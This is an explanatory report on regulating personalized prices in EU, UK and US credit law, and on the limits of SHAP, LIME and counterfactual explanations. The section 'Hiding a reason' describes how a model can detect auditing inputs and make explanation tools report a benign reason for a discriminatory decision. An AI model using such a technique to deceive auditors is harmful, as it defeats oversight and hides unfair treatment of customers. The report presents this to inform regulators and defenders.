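On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would limit some personalized prices, not just require sellers to disclose them. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The price notice would stay in a separate law, the Consumer Rights Directive. The Commission has proposed targeted amendments to that directive to reduce paperwork for sellers.

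According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 of the proposal would prohibit personalized pricing based on profiling when it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to process extra data to find out whether a consumer is either. In the blog's assessment, the ban is narrower than the headlines suggest.

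It would probably not affect the $26 price. The parent is an adult, and ordering diapers does not make her vulnerable under the proposed test, which covers disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the digital rights group EDRi in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Many parents of newborns are exhausted. The proposed wording does cover more circumstances than the present directive, which lists only infirmity, age and credulity, but the added circumstances must be grave.

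The requirement that the seller know about the vulnerability may be a bigger weakness. Suppose one hotel's software labels a guest as traveling to a funeral and raises her rate. Another hotel's model has no such label but has learned to charge more for a one-night booking made the day before by someone who has just looked up florists. Both guests pay more because they are grieving, but the second hotel can say it never identified anyone as bereaved. Since the proposal does not require sellers to look for vulnerable customers, it may reward those who avoid finding out.

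According to WIK's *Überprüfung des EU-Verbraucherrechts in Bezug auf personalisierte Online-Werbung und Preisgestaltung*, researchers who worked on the Commission's earlier review of consumer law recommended a clear non-personalized option and thought a ban on certain practices might be appropriate. A non-personalized option would help the parent only if the shop's price for anonymous visitors was low. If the shop listed the thermometer at $26 and gave everyone else coupons, the option would save her nothing.

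The proposal would also affect some prices set without personal data. When ticket prices for a concert or match move with demand, a seller that makes buyers wait in an online queue would have to keep them informed of the current price and the maximum possible price, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Anyone in the queue could easily check the stated maximum against the final price.

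The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border violations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. Until then, only the existing rules apply to sellers.

The GDPR's right to an explanation has so far survived a separate effort to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have weakened Article 22, but the member states' draft compromise dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published in June on Truth on the Market, a blog that generally favors lighter regulation, criticized the governments as likely to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed. The proposal was then moving to the European Parliament, so Articles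 15 and 22 still applied as the Court of Justice had interpreted them.

### Britain and the Oasis tickets

The EU price notice requirement never applied in the United Kingdom, which left the EU's legal system before the 2021 deadline for adopting it. British regulators, like the FTC, rely on general rules against misleading and unfair practices. The best-known recent case concerned what buyers believed was dynamic pricing.

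The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no evidence that Ticketmaster's software raised prices as demand grew during the 2024 sale of Oasis reunion tickets, according to Business Companion's *CMA secures changes from Ticketmaster following Oasis tickets investigation* (2025). Many fans in the online queue had believed that it did. Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two fixed prices, moving to the higher one when the cheaper batch ran out, without telling fans in the queue about the two prices. It had also sold "platinum" tickets at 2.5 times the standard price with no additional benefits, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

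The fans had seen a real price increase but guessed the wrong cause, just as a shopper comparing screenshots might mistake a random price test for personalization. The CMA was concerned that buyers had too little information to decide whether to keep waiting, a concern that would have applied equally if an algorithm had set the prices.

In September 2025 Ticketmaster promised the CMA that it would announce tiered prices at least 24 hours before a sale and give price information in the queue, according to Stephens Scown's *The CMA secure an undertaking from Ticketmaster*. The company must report on its compliance for two years. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the CMA made no finding that it had broken the law (Mondaq's *Ticketmaster gives undertakings following Oasis tickets investigation*).

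Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies itself for violations after that date. The maximum is £300,000 or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to RPC's *CMA secures undertakings from Ticketmaster on dynamic pricing following Oasis investigation* (2025). The official guidance *Tips for businesses using dynamic pricing* (2025) advises sellers not to assume customers understand how they set prices and not to suggest that a changing price is fixed.

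A British case against the thermometer shop would have to go further than the Ticketmaster case. The $26 price is clear and does not change while the parent is deciding, so the CMA would have to argue that she needed to know the price was personalized. That argument is close to the FTC's theory that shoppers assume everyone gets the same price.

For a sale covered by the EU notice, a merchant must be able to show that it told the customer about the personalization before she bought. If she asks for her data, it must be able to give her the records it holds on her, including its estimate of what she would pay. If the price affects her significantly, it must also be able to explain in plain words which data it used and how they affected the price, and to show an authority that the explanation matches what the software did.

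## Credit: sellers that already have to give reasons

European shoppers can demand an explanation of a price only if it affects them significantly. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse a loan, however small. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires lenders to notify people when a credit report counts against them.

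### Who gets a notice

Regulation B, the rule that sets out the ECOA duty, requires a lender that takes "adverse action" to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account, and worsening the terms of one customer's account but not everyone's.

If an applicant asks for a loan at 8% and accepts an offer at 12%, Regulation B does not entitle them to reasons. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) lists an accepted counteroffer among the cases that need no notice. In 2003 a Senate committee worried about a similar gap in the FCRA because adverse action notices were the law's "primary tool" for finding mistakes in credit reports. The Federal Reserve and FTC cited this concern in their 2010 rule on risk-based pricing (charging borrowers more when they seem less likely to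 repay). The rule requires a separate notice for people who get credit on worse terms.

| | Adverse action notice | Risk-based pricing notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Someone the lender refuses, or whose existing account it worsens | Someone who gets worse terms than many other customers because of a credit report |
| When | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | After approval, but before the borrower takes on the loan or first uses the card |
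| What it must contain | The main reasons for the decision | The fact that a credit report affected the terms, the credit score if the lender used one, and up to four factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries) |
| What the borrower can do | Get a free copy of any credit report the lender used, and dispute errors | The same |

So lenders give the fuller explanation to people they turn down. Someone who pays a higher rate learns what lowered her credit score, but not how the lender turned that score into a rate. The FTC cites the FCRA as a model for its proposed standard on personalized prices, but the FCRA's notice for a higher rate is less specific than the FTC's proposal.

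The risk-based pricing rule does define a baseline, which is the best terms available to a "substantial proportion" of the lender's customers. A borrower whose terms are materially worse gets a notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, gives lenders some shortcuts for deciding who gets one in *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices*. A lender that charges 8%, 10%, 12% or 14% can notify everyone who pays more than 8%. A card issuer can find the credit score that about 40% of its customers exceed and notify everyone below it. If that score is 720, an applicant with 700 gets a notice, and so does an applicant with no score.

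A lender can also avoid these comparisons by giving every customer her score and a chart of how scores are distributed, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. The guide explains that someone who answers an advertisement for credit at 12% and gets 12% is not entitled to a notice, even if the lender gives other people 10%. A lender could therefore send different offers to different people without giving notices, much as the thermometer shop could email coupons to selected shoppers.

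The FCRA applies to some prices outside lending. It treats a higher insurance premium as adverse action, and Ammermann notes that it also has a catch-all for decisions that go against a consumer in a transaction she started. If the thermometer shop charged the parent more because of a credit report, she could argue that the shop owed her a notice. The shop would probably avoid that claim by buying its income estimate from a data broker that says it does not produce such reports.

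### How lenders choose the reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard. They give an applicant points for each factor and approve her if the total reaches a pass mark. Almost every applicant loses points on something, so the lender needs a way to decide which lost points count as reasons.

The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts two methods for choosing the reasons, and any other that gives substantially similar results. In both, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. The lender can use the average for all applicants or for those whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark.

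Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 62 | 2 | 75 | 15 |
| Card balances | 40 | 58 | 18 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 43 | 13 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 40 | None | 45 | None |
| Total | 180 | 202 | | 223 | |

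When it gives two reasons, the lender will name card balances and length of credit history if it compares her with applicants who barely passed, or card balances and payment record if it compares her with all applicants. Both notices would be lawful, although the second points her to a payment record nearly as good as those of people the lender approved. The lender could avoid the difference by listing all three factors. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help.

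A shop has no pass mark, because it will sell to anyone who pays. It could still compare a shopper with other shoppers, but the result would depend heavily on which shoppers it chose. Suppose again that diaper orders add $10 to the software's estimate of what the parent would pay. If 50 of the shop's 200 shoppers have ordered diapers, the orders add an average of $2.50 per shopper, which is $7.50 less than they add for the parent. Half of any change in the estimate reaches the price, so the shop could say that her diaper orders raised her price by $3.75 compared with the average shopper.

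If the shop instead compared her with shoppers who pay $20, the diaper orders would account for $5. If it compared her only with other diaper buyers, the orders would account for nothing, and the shop could name the income estimate as the only reason. Regulation B prevents this kind of choice by limiting lenders to broad comparison groups. None of the retail pricing laws described so far has a similar rule.

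### When the lender uses a complex model

A scorecard adds up points, so the lender can see how much each factor contributed. That is much harder to see in a machine-learning model in which the effect of one input depends on many others.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that software that explains a model after the decision only approximates the model. Lenders must therefore be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

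A year later, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that tick boxes on a standard form. The sample form in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons, such as "length of employment", and has a space for others. Under the circular, a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason. If a model rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not good enough, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income.

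In the circular's example about shopping data, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. The words "purchasing history" would probably not be enough to explain the cut, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. If the same standard applied to retail prices, the thermometer shop would have to mention newborn diapers. In 2008, the FTC alleged that the card company CompuCredit reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

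In May 2025, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He gave no specific objection to either circular. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

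The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, which still require reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Both circulars relied heavily on that text. Lenders no longer have the agency's view on how to check explanation software or how much detail to give about shopping data, and the agency is no longer likely to press them for accurate reasons on borrowers' behalf. State attorneys general can still bring cases. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

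The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. The new rule, in force since July 21, ends liability for disparate impact, or discriminatory effect. Its two other changes do not concern notices. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its own cases and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

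This makes the notices less powerful. Congress and the courts saw them partly as a safeguard against discrimination, since a lender that has to give its reasons should hesitate to use a discriminatory one. Suppose a notice reveals that a model marked an applicant down for shopping at stores whose customers are mostly Black. Under the new rule, that fact would support a federal claim only as evidence that the lender intended to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law.

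### Whether the reasons are accurate and useful

Bank examiners check these notices. Ammermann, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wrote in 2013 that violations often involved inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing reasons. She gave no figures, so her account does not show how common bad notices are. But she was describing fairly ordinary lending decisions, so the problem did not begin with machine learning.

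An accurate notice can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. The commentary does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The sample letter for scorecard lenders includes "type of occupation" among its reasons, which the applicant can do little about.

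In the scorecard example, the notice would also list the right factor without showing the applicant how far she had to go. Her largest shortfall is on card balances, but if she paid her cards down until she had the same 58 points as people who barely passed, her total would be 198 and the lender would refuse her again. The "what if" statement that the EU's Court of Justice suggested would be more useful here, because it could show her which changes would take her past 200.

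The notices work better for finding errors. Someone who sees "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment knows to get her credit report, and she has a legal right to dispute the error. The notices help less when the lender used other data. If the lender raised the cost of credit because of information from an outside source that is not a credit reporting agency, the borrower has 60 days to ask what the information was, but the FCRA's dispute process covers credit reports.

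### Risk and willingness to pay

Lenders can defend a higher rate in a way that a shop usually cannot defend a higher price. Suppose a lender pays 5% for its own money, makes one-year loans and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If a share d of a group defaults, the lender breaks even at the rate r for which

(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1.05.

r is about 7.1% if 2% of borrowers default and about 11.7% if 6% do. The gap of 4.6 percentage points only covers the extra losses. A year later, the lender can count the defaults. If only 20 of 1,000 borrowers in the higher-rate group defaulted, when the lender had expected 60, risk did not justify the rate.

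The thermometer shop can check its prediction too, by counting whether 35% of parents buy at $26, as its formula implies. But a correct prediction shows only that parents will pay more, not that they cost more to serve. A sale also shows very little about the individual parent, who may have been willing to pay $27 or $60. So the shop differs from a lender mainly in what a correct prediction justifies, and less in whether anyone can check it.

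Lenders do not always base loan prices on risk alone. A lender might notice on its own website that an applicant seems rushed and unlikely to compare offers, and charge her an extra percentage point. If she accepted the loan, apparently neither notice rule would require the lender to tell her about this, because the information came from its own site rather than a credit report. Even in lending, then, the law mainly requires sellers to explain the part of a price that comes from a credit report.

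A shopper also cannot use the reasons as a borrower can. A borrower who pays down her credit cards becomes less likely to default, so the lender can afford to charge her less. A parent who buys her diapers elsewhere gets a cheaper thermometer only because the shop now knows less about her, so the shop has more reason than a lender to keep its explanations vague.

Another part of credit law that would carry over well is the duty to name the actual factors, in enough detail for the customer to recognize a mistake. Shoppers would also need a right to have the mistake corrected, like the one borrowers have over credit reports.

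The baseline in the risk-based pricing rule may be even more useful. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 shoppers can buy the thermometer for $20. Because that is clearly the best price available to a substantial proportion of customers, the other 50 would get a notice, whether the shop advertised $20 and added a surcharge or advertised $26 and emailed 150 coupons. Connecticut's label, by contrast, depends on a price that the seller chooses to advertise. If every shopper had a different price, the shop could use the 40% shortcut and notify everyone except the 40% with the lowest prices.

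The timing would have to match that of the risk-based pricing notice. A letter 30 days later may be soon enough for someone who can apply to another lender, but a shopper needs the information before she pays. A shop would also have to produce a reason instantly for each price it quoted, leaving staff little chance to review it.

A lender must be able to produce the notice it sent, the credit report and score it used, and the applicant's points on each factor with the averages it compared them to. If it uses a complex model, it needs evidence that the stated reasons are the actual reasons for its decision. For risk-based pricing notices, it also needs its direct comparisons, its price tiers or its cutoff score, and it must recalculate any cutoff score at least every two years.

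## Explaining a price that came from a statistical model

Many pricing models don't simply add up points for each factor, as a lender's scorecard does. A seller that has to give reasons for a price from such a model needs either a method for explaining the model or a model simple enough to understand directly.

Suppose the thermometer shop's software now uses two yes-or-no facts about each shopper. P is 1 if her orders suggest that she is a new parent, and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if she rarely compares shops. Her price in dollars is

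20 + 2P + L + 3PL.

| Shopper | P | L | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a new parent, compares shops | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Not a new parent, rarely compares | 0 | 1 | $21 |
| New parent, compares shops | 1 | 0 | $22 |
| New parent, rarely compares | 1 | 1 | $26 |

The 3PL term is an interaction that adds $3 only if both facts are true. Being a new parent adds $2 by itself and rarely comparing shops adds $1, so half of the $6 gap between the lowest and highest price can't be attributed to either fact alone.

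### Four ways to explain $26

The shop could show the parent the table, since anyone can follow a model this readable from the inputs to the price. A table would not work for a model as large as ZipRecruiter's, because 133 yes-or-no variables allow about 10^40 combinations.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now the best-known form of feature attribution. It uses a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among players who earned them together. The shop first picks a reference shopper, here someone with neither trait, who pays $20. It then adds the parent's traits one at a time and records each change in price. If P is added first, the price rises by $2 to $22, and L then adds $4. If L is added first, it adds only $1, and P then adds $5. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it attributes $3.50 to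 P and $2.50 to L. The shares always add up to the difference between the two shoppers' prices.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple approximation of the model, called a surrogate, that needs to be accurate only near one customer. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how the software invents customers similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to invented customers closer to the real one. In the thermometer example, weighting all four possible shoppers equally produces $3.50 for P and $2.50 for L, as SHAP did. Leaving out the shopper with neither trait, who differs from the parent in both, produces $5 and $4. That formula matches the other three prices exactly but implies a price of $17 for the omitted shopper, who actually pays $20.

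A counterfactual explanation changes one fact and reports the new price. The parent would have paid $22 if she had compared shops, or $21 if she had not been a new parent. She can't add these savings of $4 and $5 together, because the total would exceed the whole gap of $6.

| Explanation | Amount for being a new parent | Amount for rarely comparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference shopper has neither trait | $3.50 | $2.50 | $6.00 |
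| SHAP, reference shopper is a new parent who compares shops | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| LIME, ignoring the least similar shopper | $5.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| Counterfactual, one change at a time | $5.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |

All of these figures follow correctly from the same formula, but they would lead to different reasons on a notice. The new-parent profile comes first in most of them but does not appear in the second row.

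### Choosing the reference shopper

The second row of the table shows how much the explanation depends on the reference customer. Here the reference is a new parent who compares shops and pays $22. She has the same profile as the customer who pays $26, so the profile cannot explain the difference between their prices, and the whole $4 is attributed to L. A shop that did not want to mention babies could choose this reference.

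*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends deciding what question to answer before calculating the explanation. A seller explaining a $26 price would first decide which other price the customer is comparing it with, then pick reference shoppers who fit that comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives similar advice.

In practice, people who use SHAP often compare a customer with a large sample of other customers. Suppose that of the shop's 200 shoppers, 100 have neither trait, 50 have only L (rarely comparing prices), 30 have only P (being a new parent), and 20 have both. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that a customer's SHAP shares against a group of references are the averages of the shares against each reference. For the parent, this gives $3.00 for P and $1.85 for L, which add up to $4.85, the amount by which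 her price exceeds the average of $21.15.

But an explanation of why a parent paid more than the average of $21.15 compares her price with one the shop never offers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that a model's average output may be one that nobody who understood the situation would expect.

According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data arranged in rows and columns, as customer records are, rarely has a neutral reference point, and changing the reference from zeros to averages or medians can fundamentally change the share assigned to each factor. So a law that requires reasons has to specify the reference itself, much as Regulation B limits the groups that lenders can use to choose theirs. For personalized prices, the best reference is probably the price shown to a visitor about whom the shop knows nothing. Comparing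 a customer's price with that one shows how the customer's data changed it, which is what most of these laws are about. The shop also actually charges the reference price. But as with an advertised baseline, the shop can set it high and send out coupons.

### The steps after the prediction

Explanation software usually works on a model's prediction, and a pricing system does more than predict. The thermometer shop's software estimates V, the most a shopper might pay, and then charges (V + 12)/2. The prices in the first table correspond to

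V = 28 + 4P + 2L + 6PL.

SHAP applied to V, with the shopper who has neither trait as the reference, splits the $12 difference between $40 and $28 into $7 for P and $5 for L. Half of each amount reaches the price, matching the earlier shares of $3.50 and $2.50. The results agree only because the shop's optimizer always passes on exactly half of any change in V.

Now suppose the managers cap the thermometer's price at $22. The parent pays $22, and the explanation of V still attributes $5 to L. But she would pay $22 even if she compared shops, and $21 if she were not a new parent. A notice copied from the demand model would tell her that her shopping habits raised her price, although changing them would have saved her nothing. ZipRecruiter's $499 cap would have caused the same problem for customers whose calculated price was far above it.

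Kinjo and Ebina (2026), in *Profit-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Product Improvement*, point out that most counterfactual methods look for input changes that would alter a prediction, although businesses usually want the choice that maximizes some objective. Their method searches for the product changes that bring the most profit, and they apply it to manga sales in Japan. In insurance, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, explain predictions of how often customers will claim and how large the claims will be, but not the premium. They list this omission as a limitation. A driver could learn how to lower her predicted claims without learning how much her premium would fall.

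The shop can avoid the problem by treating everything between the inputs and the displayed price, including the caps and rounding, as a single function. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods work without knowledge of a model's inner workings, as long as someone can feed in altered records and see the results. A shop that rents its software may not be able to do that if its vendor sends only one recommended price per customer, so the contract would have to let the shop submit altered records. A vendor could agree to this without handing over its formula, though with enough queries the shop could reconstruct much of it.

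### Inputs that move together

Parents who order newborn diapers often order baby clothes too. A model trained on such data can predict almost equally well from either purchase, so chance may decide which one it relies on. Retraining it next month might change the stated reason from diapers to clothes while barely changing anyone's price.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method of ranking a model's inputs can always be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose two equally good models rank diapers and baby clothes in opposite orders. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the other. A ranking that stayed the same would have to contradict one of the models or call the two inputs a tie, which would make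 it incomplete. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related forms of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused a loan, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% contained at least one pair of correlated inputs whose order of importance flipped in more than a tenth of retrained models. But correlation alone does not cause these flips. Real loan records from Lending Club had three correlated pairs and no flips, because one input in each pair clearly mattered more. ZipRecruiter's pricing model looks more vulnerable, since its list of relevant variables changed with each refitting.

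Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP results over at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the loan simulation, this gave every applicant a stable main reason. But only one of the 25 models made the decision, and an average over the others describes what lenders with similar data would tend to do. A notice based on that average may not satisfy a court that asks for the principles "actually applied", as the EU's Court of Justice did. A seller could solve this by also averaging the 25 models' prices and charging the result.

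Correlated inputs also make proxies harder to find. Suppose an auditor suspects that a shop's prices track race through customers' postcodes. If the software also records the distance to the nearest store, one version may rely on postcode and the next on distance. Seeing distance ranked first, the auditor could wrongly conclude that postcode hardly matters. Caraker and colleagues prove that SHAP audits for this kind of discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated.

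Counterfactuals can miss a proxy too. Suppose the software charges $26 to anyone who has ordered diapers or baby clothes, and a parent has ordered both. Deleting either record alone leaves her price at $26, so testing one input at a time would show no effect from either. SHAP does show an effect, attributing $3 to each record. A counterfactual that deletes both records at once would also show one. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which inputs to test together.

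SHAP can also mislead when it "removes" an input, because some versions estimate the missing value from the remaining inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that these versions can give a large share to an input the model never uses. A shop could then name baby clothes as a reason for a price because they suggest a new parent, even though its formula uses only diaper orders.

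### Different methods, different runs

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally greater on a dataset of German loan applicants, possibly because it had more inputs.

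Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and students and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favorite method, or did not know how to choose. A seller with conflicting explanations of a price could pick the one that sounds best to customers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. This would reduce a seller's freedom to choose which reasons to give for a price, but the methods can agree and still be wrong.

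SHAP can also give different explanations for the same prediction from one run to the next. An exact calculation must consider every combination of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of combinations, so most general-purpose versions work with samples, including a random sample of reference customers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the loan applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, with a new sample of 100 reference customers each time. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top reason for a neural network's prediction differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On the much smaller German dataset, the top reason kept first place about 96% of the time.

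One fix is to use the same compressed set of typical customers every time. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the answers much more consistent. But on the larger dataset, the top three reasons often differed from those produced with the full set of reference customers, so the more consistent answers were answers to a different question.

An explanation that must appear beside the price also has to be computed quickly. One of their tests took about 24 hours on a data center graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly 10 seconds each, which is too slow.

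It is partly predictable which reasons change. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, retrained a model of credit card defaults and found that the consistency of an input's SHAP values depended on how important the input was. In the thermometer example, the shares for P and L differ by only $1, so a modest sampling error could reverse their order.

### Hiding a reason

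The errors described so far were unintentional, but Slack and colleagues showed that a company could deliberately make LIME and SHAP report a harmless reason for a discriminatory decision. Their attack works because both methods test a model on altered records, many of which don't look like real people.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a lending model, built on German credit data, that decided purely by the applicant's sex. A second program wrapped around the model had learned to tell real records from altered ones. Real applicants got the decision based on sex, while altered records got one based on the loan rate as a share of income. LIME named the income measure as the top reason for 91% of applicants, and SHAP stopped naming sex as the top reason for 85%. The version that fooled LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original model, and the version that fooled SHAP matched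 it 80% of the time.

A shop could use this attack to hide how it sets prices. SHAP might attach the parent's diaper orders to a stranger's one-minute-old account. The shop's software could detect the odd combination and price the altered record by delivery distance instead, and the shop could then show a regulator an explanation that left out the diaper orders. Most sellers have no reason to do this, but a regulator should not treat an explanation as proof that a seller does not use certain data. *SHLIME* (2025) describes work on a defense against the attack.

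A simpler safeguard is to test the software on records of the kind it processes every day. If an investigator replaces the parent's entire record with an anonymous visitor's, the record contains nothing unusual for the software to detect. The seller could give that record a special price only by giving real anonymous visitors the same price.

### What to change, and by how much

Customers may want to know what they could do to pay less, but an attribution often can't tell them. Suppose the price rises with each diaper order up to five and then falls, because the software has learned that the heaviest buyers know what diapers usually cost. A parent with seven orders pays $24, and the reference shopper with none pays $20. SHAP correctly attributes the $4 difference to her orders. She might conclude that an eighth order would raise her price, when it would lower it.

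Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general limit on methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between a model's output and a reference value and which treat each input separately when the model has no interactions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, people who rely on these shares cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the output, or whether the input has any local effect at all.

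A theorem about all possible models may not describe the models that companies actually train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five datasets of ordinary records and three of images, then tested the explanations on 20 examples. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that look only at small changes, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the ordinary records.

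Running the model repeatedly with different inputs can show which ones affect the price. For a model with ten inputs whose output changes fairly smoothly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of cases in which changing an input by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. At a thousandth of a second per price, those runs would take 20 seconds. Finding the price for one specific alternative set of inputs takes a single run.

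Even a correct "what if" can be poor advice. Fernandes Machado and Huang describe a Florida policyholder for whom moving some belongings upstairs would cut predicted flood damage from 46% to 31% of the insured value. But the model was so uncertain about this case that damage of 56% was still within its expected range. They also searched for changes that would cut predicted car accident claims by 10%, using 1,000 records from a synthetic dataset modeled on a Canadian insurance program. Depending on the search method, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the suggestions passed a test of whether actual claims would probably meet the target. The suggestions that passed required drivers to change 2.7 habits on average instead of 1.4.

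This matters more to insurers than to shops, because an insurer's advice has to be right about the driver, while a shop only has to report correctly what its own software would have charged. Acting on the shop's report still may not lower the parent's price. The shop might infer from her browsing on its own site that she rarely compares prices, in which case checking other shops on a different device would leave L at 1 and her price at $26.

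People also differ in which changes they find acceptable, so the numerically smallest change may not be the easiest for a given customer. In a 2025 study of hypothetical credit refusals, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, participants chose suggestions fitted to their own preferences 80.2% of the time on average.

### Rerunning the price

These results leave sellers with a fairly simple option. Instead of estimating how much each input contributed, the shop can rerun the price without the customer's data, as an investigator could with Delta's fares. It needs to prepare before the sale:

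1. Write down the reference, such as a visitor with no account and no browsing history who wants the same item delivered to the same area at the same time.
2. Save every input with each price, along with the unit cost, the stock level, the software version, the business rules and any random draw.
3. When someone asks about a price, load the saved version, replace the customer's data with the reference values and run the whole system through to the displayed price.

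For the parent, the answer is $20 instead of $26. The calculation includes the optimizer and any cap, involves no sampling, and gives the same result every time. Because the shop fixed the reference beforehand, it cannot choose a favorable comparison afterward. Saving the model version matters as much as saving the inputs, since a model retrained since the sale might produce a price of $25 and a different explanation.

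The shop must also specify what "without data" means, because the way software fills in missing facts can change the price. The safest reference is how the shop treats real anonymous visitors.

A single rerun shows the total effect of the data but not which data mattered. To find that out, the shop can sort its inputs into a few groups, such as past orders, browsing, device and purchased data, and rerun the price for every combination of groups. Four groups need 16 runs and produce exact SHAP shares of the final price. ZipRecruiter's 133 variables came from 12 registration answers, so treating each answer as one group would take 4,096 runs. Putting diapers and baby clothes in the same group also avoids an arbitrary choice between them. The partial combinations still contain odd records, so an investigator who suspects deception should give most weight to the run that removes all the groups.

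Rerunning the model removes the customer's data from the request but not from the model's training. Even with better records, the rerun therefore shows what this software would have charged a stranger, not what the customer would have paid if the shop had never personalized prices.

### What readable prices cost

A seller could also avoid the problem by using a model that needs no explanation. In the thermometer example the difficulty comes from the interaction. If the shop dropped it and charged

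20 + 3P + 1.50L,

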